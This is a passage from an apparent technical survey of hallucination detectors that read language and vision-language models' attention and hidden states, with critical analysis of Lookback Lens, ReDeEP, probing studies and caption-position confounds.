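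The question-anchored pathway looks much like recall. Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more accurate than answer-anchored ones and involved more popular subjects. They conclude that models use information from the question when they have the relevant knowledge and fall back on patterns in the answer when they don't.

The sorting rule alone could produce some of this pattern. Suppose that blocking the question usually makes the probe rate answers as hallucinated. Answers it first rated as sound would then change rating and be classed as question-anchored, while those it first rated as hallucinated would keep their rating and be classed as answer-anchored. Since the probe is fairly accurate, the question-anchored group would contain more correct answers even if there were only one mechanism.

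The distinction has some practical value. On PopQA with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.887. Combining a separate probe for each pathway raised it to 0.921, while combining two ordinary probes gave 0.891. A method that also adjusts attention from the answer to the question reached 0.940. But these scores don't separate the kinds of error, so the improvement may come mainly from unassociated errors, which probes already detect well.

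The two-pathway account fits the recall explanation better than it fits a general truth signal. Patching can't distinguish truth from recall for question-anchored answers, because swapping in a subject from another question breaks the association as well as making the answer false. For example, "Columbia" is a wrong answer for Ohio, but it is also less strongly associated with Ohio than with South Carolina. A more decisive test would keep the subject and change only the relation, such as changing "taught in" to "was born in" for Obama and Chicago. The association would remain strong but the claim would become false, so only a probe that tracks truth should change its output.

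## Signals of departure from a supplied document

Truth is hard to separate from recall partly because nobody has a full record of what a model has learned. When the source is a document in the prompt, researchers can read it. They count a statement as an error if the document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. If the document misprints a date, for example, they count it as an error when the model corrects the date from its own knowledge, but not when it repeats the misprint.

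*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which add information the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the paper's example, a man called Deckard can afford a Nubian goat for his wife, whose name is Iran. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contains an intrinsic error. Calling the Nubian goat a British breed in a summary is an extrinsic error, even though the claim is true.

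### Attention to the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model attends less to the source, and more to its own earlier words, when it departs from the source. For each attention head and each new token, they computed

lookback ratio = S / (S + N),

where S is the average attention weight per source token and N is the average per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head places 0.6 of its weight on a source of 100 tokens and 0.4 on the 10 tokens already written. Then S is 0.006, N is 0.04 and the ratio is 0.13. If the head shifts to 0.95 on the source and 0.05 on the answer, the ratio rises to 0.66. But the ratio also depends on length. With the original split, it would be 0.43 once the answer had 50 tokens, so a detector could partly be picking up how far into the answer a word comes.

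LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads, which give 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a stretch of text and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. For labels, they had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. The table compares this classifier's AUROC with that of a probe on the hidden states at layer 28.

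| Detector and training task | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ratios, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Attention ratios, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

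A marked span is either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. A live detector isn't given the boundaries of such spans, so windows are a more realistic test. On windows, the attention ratios transferred better than hidden states, but still poorly, and hidden states were clearly better on the training task.

The original idea also held for only some heads. In those heads, more attention to the source went with supported text, but in others it went with errors. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, a classifier using all heads scored 0.85. One limited to the 100 most useful heads of the first kind scored 0.75, and one limited to the second kind scored 0.74. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind keep an answer consistent with itself.

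The useful heads also differ between models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was only 0.04. When they trained Lookback Lens on five models and tested it on a sixth, its average AUROC was 0.515, or 0.571 after they matched up similar heads. Their own detector, which ignores the numbering of heads and also uses token probabilities, reached 0.694. It did almost as well (0.677) on answers written without a document, so at least part of its signal can't be departure from a source.

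### Copying and recall

Since heavy attention doesn't guarantee a large effect on the answer, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure both the use of the document and the competing influence of knowledge from training. Their method computes two scores for each token of an answer:

1. The external context score measures how closely the answer resembles the source text a head attends to. For each head, the method takes the 10% of source tokens with the most attention and averages their final-layer hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's final hidden state.
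2. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The method applies the logit lens just before and just after the layer and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of word probabilities.

A token's hallucination score is then

α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores),

where the sums cover the layers and heads most closely related to errors in training data, and α and β are positive weights. With one layer, one head and both weights set to 1, a token with a parametric score of 0.2 and a context score of 0.7 would get −0.5. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.3, it would get 0.1 and look more suspicious.

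In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be "copying heads", which carry information about earlier tokens to the output. Later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise mainly because the model loses information that the copying heads retrieved, while feed-forward layers add too much knowledge from training.

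The two scores don't establish this much, because any statement that departs from the source will tend to have a low context score, whatever caused the departure. A feed-forward layer can also change a prediction while processing information from the document, and the method would still count the change as recall. To test causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the selected feed-forward layers. Both changes lowered the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. The selected heads and layers therefore matter for faithful answers, but the test doesn't show that they cause the errors models make without these interventions.

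As a detector, ReDeEP scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on RAGTruth for three Llama models, only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each. On a second dataset, its lead was 0.03 to 0.12. However, on RAGTruth's Llama-2-7B answers, Dubanowska and colleagues' baseline, which used only the type of task, scored close to ReDeEP. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found another problem with a similar measure, the size of each feed-forward layer's output. Its relation to errors reversed in all seven models they tested when they moved from documents cut to 1,200 characters to a benchmark with documents of about 3,000.

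### The electric-sheep study

CH-Wang and colleagues made fewer assumptions about mechanism and trained probes directly on hidden states. Llama-2-13B wrote summaries of news articles, replies in a conversation based on a supplied fact, and descriptions of restaurants from lists of attributes. Three people marked the smallest stretch of text in each response that would have to change to match the source, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. In addition to these natural errors, the researchers assembled edited ones. They used human-written summaries that others had altered, and they changed the supplied facts or attributes while keeping the human-written responses the same.

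The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a response contains any natural error. Guessing can achieve a high F1 score when errors are common, and 70% of replies in the conversations contained one.

| Training data | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best guessing rate) | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Natural errors, same task | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited errors, same task | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
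| Natural errors, same task, smaller set | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Natural errors, other two tasks, smaller set | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

On their own task, the probes outperformed an expert annotator, who scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79. They were less precise at marking the exact spans, where the best probe scored 0.55, 0.81 and 0.56 and the expert scored 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56.

Transfer was poor overall but uneven. On restaurants, probes trained on edited errors or on the other two tasks did no better than guessing, while on summaries, training on the other tasks barely reduced performance. A probe trained only on summaries had an F1 of only 0.06 on restaurants, which means it flagged hardly any of the errors. F1 depends on the threshold, so this probe may still have ranked the responses reasonably well.

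The probes reached 95% of their peak F1 as early as layer 4 of 40, but for the conversations, guessing alone reaches about 85% of the peak, so a probe at 95% has gained only about two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Extrinsic errors (additions) were easier to detect than intrinsic ones (contradictions) at every layer, at least among the edited summaries. This may be because nothing in the source resembles an addition, whereas a contradiction can reuse the source's words.

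### Detectors on other models

CH-Wang and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes, they do", but two of their own results suggest that the hidden states reflect a mismatch between a text and its source, whoever wrote the text. First, they ran the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on text from the 13-billion version and found no significant difference in how well probes detected the errors in that text. Second, they took probes trained on natural errors and tested them on human-written responses whose sources had been edited. The F1 was 0.90 for the conversations and 0.94 for the restaurants, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything. The probe for summaries failed this test, with an F1 of 0.17.

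Lookback Lens gives similar evidence. Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on text written by the 7B model and trained detectors on the larger model's attention. Detectors trained on one task and tested on the other scored 0.84 in both directions, about the same as detectors trained on the 7B model's own attention.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) give a document and a continuation to a model called the observer. A linear probe then classifies the observer's hidden state at the final full stop to detect whether the continuation departs from the document. With Gemma-2 observers, the probe's F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens, the strongest alternative. The probe was also tested on ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence either fits the beginning or contradicts it,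 for example when a bald character goes for a haircut. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for word overlap and 0.48 for Lookback Lens. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every story would score 0.67, which is higher than either baseline.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote both the sound sentences and the errors as instructed. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on edited errors works less well for detecting natural ones, so the news scores probably overstate how well errors that models make unprompted can be detected.

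O'Neill and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-2B along the probe's direction while it summarised news. The hallucination rate was 86% with the strongest steering towards "hallucinated" and 35% with the strongest steering away from it. However, the strongest steering away also made 84% of the summaries repetitive, compared with under 5% for the strongest steering towards. Across a million passages of ordinary text, the Gemma-2-9B probe gave its lowest scores to passages full of repetition. The direction may therefore partly separate new wording from repeated wording. A model that repeats itself has fewer chances to add an unsupported detail, so the lower hallucination rate is weak evidence that steering made the model more faithful.

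Singh and colleagues used seven small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, to check answers attributed to other models. The best detector for each small model scored 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth. They compare this with 0.73 for ReDeEP, but that figure covers only answers from Llama-2-7B, and ReDeEP reached 0.82 for the 13B version. The detectors' inputs also include the output of a separate, ready-made hallucination detector and measures of the answer's length and word overlap, so the scores don't isolate what the small models' internal activity contributes.

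The researchers also emphasise that attention features account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But by the paper's own counts, these make up roughly 85% to 96% of the listed features, so they would be expected to have a large share of the importance even if they were no more informative than the rest. The researchers do make a good practical case for outside detectors, which can check text from a model whose hidden states the user can't access.

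In the most direct comparison, *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which an error begins. They tested detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions, using either Mistral's own hidden states or those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The best AUPRC was 0.221 with Mistral's states and 0.242 with SmolLM2's, compared with 0.005 for guessing. SmolLM2's states did better only with the three classifiers that enforce a consistent sequence of labels, and Mistral's did better with the other two. The test set had just 57 error onsets and the researchers ran each classifier once, so the result is best treated as a tie, though an informative one because SmolLM2 is much smaller than Mistral.

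### Testing for self-knowledge

An outside model is given the document and the answer, but has no access to the network that wrote the answer. If a detector on the outside model works as well as one on the original network, comparing the answer with the document is enough to explain both scores. The signal in the original network may not mean that the network "knew" it was making something up. Equal performance doesn't rule this out, though, since the two models could reach the same score in different ways.

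A transformer's hidden states depend on its parameters and the tokens so far, so apart from rounding they are the same whether the model is writing a text or processing it afterwards. Recording them during writing therefore wouldn't settle whether the model has self-knowledge. The writer differs from other models in that the text came from its own predictions. Evidence of self-knowledge would be that the writer detects its own errors better than other models that are equally good at checking documents.

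A fair test needs at least two models, A and B, and answers from both. If "A on B" stands for the AUROC of a detector that uses A's hidden states on B's answers, the average advantage of being the writer is

½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)].

Suppose A scores 0.85 on its own answers and 0.82 on B's, while B scores 0.83 on A's answers and 0.80 on its own. A outscores B by 0.02 on both sets, so A is the better checker but has no added advantage on its own text. If B instead scored 0.80 on A's answers and 0.87 on its own, each model would outscore the other by 0.05 on its own text, and a difference in overall checking ability couldn't explain that. The comparison requires the detectors to have the same labels and the same amount of training data.

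Gupta and Buscaldi's RAGTruth comparison covers only the first half of this formula, because all the answers came from Mistral. Obeso and colleagues' experiment with five models is closer to the full design. The slight drop they found on other models' text is compatible with a small advantage, but those models were recalling facts without a document.

Even if the writer's hidden states clearly outperformed the outside detector, the advantage could reflect ordinary uncertainty. When a model gives two words similar probabilities and picks the wrong one, its token probabilities show that uncertainty, while another model might have strongly favored one word. Researchers could add the writer's token probabilities to the outside detector and check whether the writer's hidden states still improve on it. If they did, particularly before the first wrong word appeared, the hidden states would contain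 information about the writer's errors that is not available from the document, the text or the token probabilities.

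## Measures that link a generated word to image patches

An image in the prompt is a source, like a document, but it contains no text to compare with the answer. To check whether "car" in a caption comes from the image, researchers look in the attention weights or hidden states for a link between the word and particular image patches. Most of this work concerns object hallucinations, in which a model mentions an object that isn't in the image.

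### From patches to image tokens

Many of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a small open VLM that represents each picture as 576 image tokens, placed before the user's instruction and the caption. A small network called the connector converts the vision network's output for each patch into one image token. Because each token corresponds to one patch, researchers can plot a score for every token on the picture. Other VLMs lose this correspondence. MiniGPT-4, for example, condenses the whole image into 32 tokens.

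In LLaVA, a token's hidden states can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden states at the image tokens don't depend on the instruction or caption that follows. A score computed from these states alone is therefore the same wherever the object appears in the caption. Scores that use attention from the word, or the word's hidden state, can change with what the model wrote before it.

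### How researchers label hallucinated objects

Most studies use CHAIR, a labelling method that Anna Rohrbach and colleagues published in 2018, together with COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects from 80 classes. CHAIR searches a caption for the names of these classes and their synonyms. A mention counts as hallucinated if the image's annotations don't include that class. There are two summary rates:

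CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

If one caption mentions four real objects and another mentions three real ones and an invented one, CHAIR_I is 1/8 and CHAIR_S is 1/2.

CHAIR matches words without their context, which causes predictable errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. If a caption mentions the colour orange, CHAIR counts a hallucinated fruit. If it calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts hallucinated people, and if it quotes the words "cat in the house" from a shirt, CHAIR counts a hallucinated cat. CHAIR also misses some hallucinations. If a caption describes two people and the image shows only one, CHAIR doesn't count an error,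 because the class "person" is present. Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main results, though including it didn't change their conclusions. Researchers also have to find the right token for each object, and a simple search for "table" may match "tablecloth" instead.

CHAIR also checks only whether a mentioned object is present in the image. It counts "a red car" as correct if the image contains a car of any colour, and it counts lucky guesses as correct too. Its labels therefore don't show whether a mention came from the image, which is what most of the measures below are meant to detect.

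### Attention to the image and to earlier words

The simplest idea is to add up how much attention a word pays to the image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, call the total weight that one head places on the image tokens the visual attention ratio. Their Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) averages it over the heads in each layer and adds up the averages:

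SVAR = Σ (over layers 5 to 18) of the average over heads of [total attention to image tokens].

Suppose a layer has two heads, one with 0.20 of its weight on the image and one with 0.04, for an average of 0.12. If all 14 layers had the same average, SVAR would be 14 × 0.12 = 1.68. This is close to the average of 1.70 that the researchers measured for real objects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Hallucinated objects averaged 1.25. The two groups overlap considerably, and SVAR separated them with an AUROC of about 0.74.

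The choice of layers came from applying the logit lens to the image tokens. In layers 5 to 18, the resulting words had little to do with the patches, although attention to the image was already high. In layers 19 to 26, the words matched the patches much better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues infer that the model first gathers visual information and then interprets it. If it gathers too little in the first stage, or mixes information from several objects, it may name the wrong object.

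Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure attention to the earlier words of the caption instead. They start from the mutual information between the image and the next word, given the instruction and the words so far:

I = H(next word | instruction, earlier words) − H(next word | instruction, earlier words, image).

H is entropy, the uncertainty of the model's prediction. If the image hardly reduces it, the model is probably continuing the text from expectation. The first term requires a prediction without the image, which the researchers approximated by averaging the predictions for a fixed set of other images, one for each object class. On COCO that means 80 extra runs for every caption. Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) avoids this cost:

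PAS = average over heads of [total attention to earlier caption words], in the first layer.

The name is short for "preliminary" output. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so PAS is closely related to image attention. If a layer places 0.12 of its attention on the image, 0.45 on the token that opens the sequence, 0.13 on the instruction and 0.30 on earlier caption words, PAS is 0.30. If PAS rises to 0.40, the other three shares must fall by a total of 0.10.

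Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue that reliance on earlier words is a more direct sign of hallucination than neglect of the image is, but their figures support this only weakly. In LLaVA's first layer, each of the four attention shares had an AUROC between 0.831 and 0.842 on COCO. In Shikra, another VLM, attention to earlier words was clearly better than attention to the image (0.845 against 0.770), but attention to the instruction also reached 0.845.

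It is also unclear what PAS can reveal about how the model uses the image. In the first layer, the hidden state that determines a word's attention contains little more than a word and its position, so it can't reflect what later layers extract from the image. The total also tends to grow with the number of earlier words, and Chen and colleagues found that a word's position in the caption alone is a competitive detector.

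### Reading objects from the patches

Other measures use hidden states to check whether the image tokens contain the object. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, apply the logit lens to every image token in every layer and take the highest probability of the object's name:

Internal Confidence(o) = max over layers l and image tokens i of softmax(W · h_l(i))_o.

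Here h_l(i) is the hidden state of image token i at layer l, W is the output layer, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Across 5,000 COCO images, Internal Confidence tended to be higher for objects that were present than for absent ones. The patches with the highest probabilities for an object also tended to show it, even though LLaVA's training doesn't directly require image tokens to resemble words.

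With 576 image tokens and 32 layers, the measure takes the maximum of 18,432 readings, so one misleading reading is enough to produce a high score. It also doesn't use the word's hidden state or anything else about the caption.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues tested whether this kind of information affects what the model writes. They took the hidden state t of an object's name and edited each image token's hidden state h that had a positive product with it:

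h′ = h − α × (h·t / ‖t‖²) × t.

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of h that points along t. The researchers used α = 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses that part and makes it two and a half times as large. The edit removed 86% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of correctly mentioned ones. They conclude that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the image tokens. The results fit this conclusion, but hallucinated mentions may instead be less stable in general, in which case many other large edits would remove them too.

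Contextual Lens, which Anirudh Phukan and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't translate image tokens into vocabulary. It compares the hidden state of the generated word with that of each image token and keeps the closest match:

Contextual Lens(o) = max over image tokens i of cos(h(i), h(o)).

A word's hidden state includes information from its context, so "glass" in a sentence about a window can match different patches than "glass" in a sentence about a dinner table, whereas the logit lens uses the same output weights for both. But a single misleading patch can again distort the maximum.

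Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, reduce this problem by averaging over several patches and adding a comparison with the whole scene. The measure, Global-Local Similarity, has three steps:

1. The local score uses the logit lens to choose the K image tokens that give the object's name the highest probability, then averages their cosine similarity to the word's hidden state.
2. The global score is the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of the last token of the instruction, which can draw on the whole image.
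3. The final score is w × global + (1 − w) × local.

For LLaVA, the best settings were K = 32 and w = 0.6. Two of Park and Li's examples show why both scores help. At a birthday party, LLaVA mentioned a dining table that wasn't there. The global score was high because a table suits the scene, but no patch closely matched it. In a picture of a motorcycle, LLaVA mentioned a handbag, which doesn't suit the scene, but the leather seat looked enough like one to raise the local score. If the table scored 0.6 globally and 0.2 locally, the handbag 0.2 and 0.6, and a real birthday cake 0.6 on both, the combined scores would be 0.44, 0.36 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would then separate the cake from the two hallucinations, which neither score could do alone.

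### Spread and local agreement

A total can hide where the attention goes. Two words may each place 12% of their attention on the image, one on a single compact region and the other in small amounts across the whole picture. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, therefore look at the spatial pattern. Their Attention Dispersion Score (ADS) starts with the average attention map of a layer. They keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, join neighbouring ones into regions and discard very small regions, which often reflect attention sinks (tokens that attract attention whatever their content). The score is then

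ADS = (1 − m) × Ĥ,

where m is the attention inside the remaining regions and Ĥ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m is 0.6 and Ĥ is 0.9, ADS is 0.36. If the attention is more scattered, with an m of 0.2 and an Ĥ of 0.95, it is 0.76. As written, the formula doesn't rescale the attention map before computing m. If the map contains the raw weights, m can never exceed the total attention to the image, and ADS partly measures the amount of attention as well as its spread.

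The second indicator, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), averages the cosine similarity between the word and its k most similar patches at each layer. With k = 1, it becomes Contextual Lens at one layer. It differs from the local part of Global-Local Similarity mainly in how it chooses the patches.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each indicator's values across all layers, using captions for 4,000 COCO images. They used CHAIR labels with an additional check by GPT-4o.

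| Model | F1 with ADS | F1 with CGC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Real objects had more compact attention and closer matches than hallucinated ones, especially in the early and middle layers. A detector that combined such features with hidden states reached up to 90% accuracy. But high accuracy is easier to reach when most mentions are real. In Chen and colleagues' sample of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, about a quarter of the objects were hallucinated, so a detector that called every object real would be right about 75% of the time.

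### Do hallucinated words draw less attention to the image?

SVAR and PAS both assume that a model relies less on the image when it hallucinates. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found the expected gap in four models. Dividing their SVAR averages by the number of layers gives the share of attention on the image:

| Model | Layers | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12.1% | 8.9% |
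| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 53.3% | 49.4% |

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention in layers 20 to 27 while the model described 500 COCO images. They report no systematic difference between real and hallucinated objects. In both cases, attention settled on particular regions of the image.

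The content of the most attended regions did differ between real and invented objects. When LLaVA mentioned a suitcase that was in the image, the logit lens turned the most attended patches into word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". When it mentioned a cell phone that wasn't there, the most attended area was a blurry patch of ground, and the logit lens gave nothing related to a phone. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, which achieved an F1 of 0.79. It applies the logit lens to the three most attended patches and flags the generated word if the results aren't close to it in meaning.

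They also covered the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. Some hallucinated objects disappeared, such as a "bowl" that had come from a round, ceramic-looking area. Others, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, remained while attention moved elsewhere. The researchers attribute the first kind to unclear visual evidence and the second to expectations from context, and estimate that the first is about twice as common. That estimate is probably too high, because any change to an image can lead the model to write a different caption, and a hallucination that disappears for that reason still counts as the first kind.

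The choice of model can't explain the conflict, since both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B. Labelling errors are also unlikely to explain it. Both groups used COCO annotations to identify hallucinations, and random errors would shrink a gap without removing it. If a fifth of the "hallucinated" objects were actually present, a true gap of 3 percentage points would still appear as 2.4. The samples may have differed, however. About 30% of the object tokens in Jiang, Chen and colleagues' sample were hallucinated, while Wang and colleagues report a CHAIR_I of 20% for the same model. Wang and colleagues' captions may have been shorter, because they asked only for a description, while Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked for a detailed one.

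The difference in layers is the most plausible explanation, because the two ranges don't overlap. Attention to the image could differ in layers 5 to 18 and be equal in layers 20 to 27. An experiment by Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggests that these stages do differ. When they increased LLaVA's attention to the image in layers 5 to 18, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 25%. The same change in layers 19 to 26 had no benefit. A slightly stronger increase in the earlier layers cut the share to 1%, but it also lowered the F1 score for naming the objects in the image from 76 to 49, so the captions were much less informative.

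In late layers, the amount of attention to the image also differs between real and hallucinated objects, but averaging across heads can hide the difference. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the image attention of every head in layers 19 to 26, and it separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for layers 5 to 18. This seems to contradict the explanation by layers, but the classifier received a separate value for each head, whereas Wang and colleagues compared averages. If one head places 0.3 of its weight on the image for real objects and 0.1 for hallucinated ones, and another head does the reverse, the average is 0.2 in both cases, even though either head alone would separate them perfectly. Chuang and colleagues found a similar mixture of heads in text-only models.

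Position in the caption may contribute to the gap in the earlier layers. Hallucinated objects tend to come late, when the model has more of its own words to attend to. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that SVAR depends heavily on position. A direct test would measure every head in both ranges on the same captions and compare real and hallucinated objects at similar positions.

Even if the gap were confirmed, the attended patches might not contain the object. Park and Li found that attention often gives more weight to irrelevant parts of the image. When they used attention to choose the patches for their local score, the AUROC in LLaVA was 0.663, compared with 0.788 when they used the logit lens.

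## Tests of whether image-based detectors respond to the image

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much seven detectors rely on a word's position in the caption instead of on the image. They used six VLMs' captions of 5,000 COCO images. Five detectors use the network's internal activity. SVAR and PAS measure attention, while Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and Global-Local Similarity use hidden states. The other two, entropy and negative log-likelihood, use only the model's output. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gave the word a low probability.

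As a baseline, the researchers scored each object by how many tokens into the caption it first appears, treating later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. This score ignores both the image and the meaning of the words. The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | Average, six models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
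| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| Global-Local Similarity | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.802 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.749 |
| Position | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.727 |

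On average, only SVAR and PAS beat position in the caption alone. Dividing position by the caption's length improves it slightly as a predictor, but a detector that runs while the caption is being generated can't do this because the final length isn't available yet.

The best internal measure's lead over position varied between models. It was at most 0.006 in the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, but 0.04 to 0.08 in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. It was only 0.014 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.020 in InternVL3.5-8B, so the lead isn't reliably larger in newer models. Position was also weaker on Objects365, another collection of photographs, where it averaged 0.660 and Global-Local Similarity averaged 0.714.

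### Moving a word forward in the caption

Four of the internal measures (all except Internal Confidence) had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with position in LLaVA-1.5-13B. That alone doesn't show that they depend on position, because hallucinations tend to come late, so any good detector would correlate with position to some extent.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the object's position in the caption directly. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the sentences before the one with the object and recomputed the scores. Since this also removes content, in a second version they replaced the earlier sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." If, for example, a score drops by 1.0 after deletion and by 0.2 after replacement, lost content explains 20% of the drop and position explains the other 80%.

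In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 20% of the drop for Contextual Lens, 67% for Global-Local Similarity, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The results for the two attention measures are unsurprising, because deleting earlier words shifts their share of attention to other tokens. Internal Confidence can't change in this test, since it uses only the image tokens. Negative log-likelihood and entropy tended to rise rather than drop, probably because a word is harder to predict without the text that led up to it.

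These percentages describe shifts in average scores, so they don't mean that 98% of PAS's ability to detect hallucinations comes from position. PAS could drop equally for all objects after a deletion and still separate real from hallucinated objects at the same position. Position had a smaller direct effect on the internal measures in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, although SVAR and PAS still depended on it.

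### Replacing the image with a grey one

In the next test, Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but gave the model a uniform grey image. A detector that uses the picture should then do no better than guessing, which for LLaVA-1.5-13B means an AUPRC of about 0.23. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to that level or below. Contextual Lens and Global-Local Similarity scored slightly above it, but SVAR and PAS hardly changed. SVAR measures attention to the image tokens, but in this model its ability to detect hallucinations depends little on what those tokens show.

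The smaller LLaVA model and InstructBLIP gave similar results. But SVAR did get worse without the image in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and so did PAS in InternVL2. Whether a detector responds to the image therefore also depends on the model. The result can also change with a new version of a model. For example, SVAR was less sensitive to the image in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers also used the grey image to sort hallucinations by their source. They classed a hallucination as language-based if the model, given the grey image and the caption so far, would still write the hallucinated object next, and as image-sensitive otherwise. On language-based hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-13B, every internal measure beat the output-based detectors, negative log-likelihood and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the output-based detectors matched the best internal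 measure and beat some other internal measures by up to 0.11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage of internal measures comes from language-based hallucinations.

The sorting rule probably creates part of this contrast. If the model would write a word without seeing the picture, the text already makes that word very likely, so its negative log-likelihood tends to be low and an output-based detector will tend to miss it. The two groups also differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who covered only the most attended patches. With those patches covered, the model could still hallucinate a microwave because it sees the rest of the kitchen.

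### Asking for small objects first

Chen and colleagues suggest that a word's position helps detect confabulation in ordinary captions because models describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. Models may also infer new objects from those they have already mentioned, which would make later words less reliable.

To change the order in which the models usually mention objects, the researchers asked them to start with the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see parts of the image, as people with impaired sight might plausibly want. Hallucinations then came much earlier in the descriptions. For objects that LLaVA-1.5-13B mentioned under both prompts, position in the description predicted hallucinations no better than the output-based detectors did. SVAR and PAS were close to chance, and the other three internal measures now did better than they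 did. The effect was strongest in the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP and weaker in the other three models.

This result fits the first explanation better, because early in a caption a model has mentioned few objects from which to infer new ones. But asking for hard-to-see things may itself lead a model to invent some. With the opposite prompt, which asked for the most obvious objects first, position divided by caption length had an average score of 0.818, about the same as the best internal measure.

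### Combining the measures

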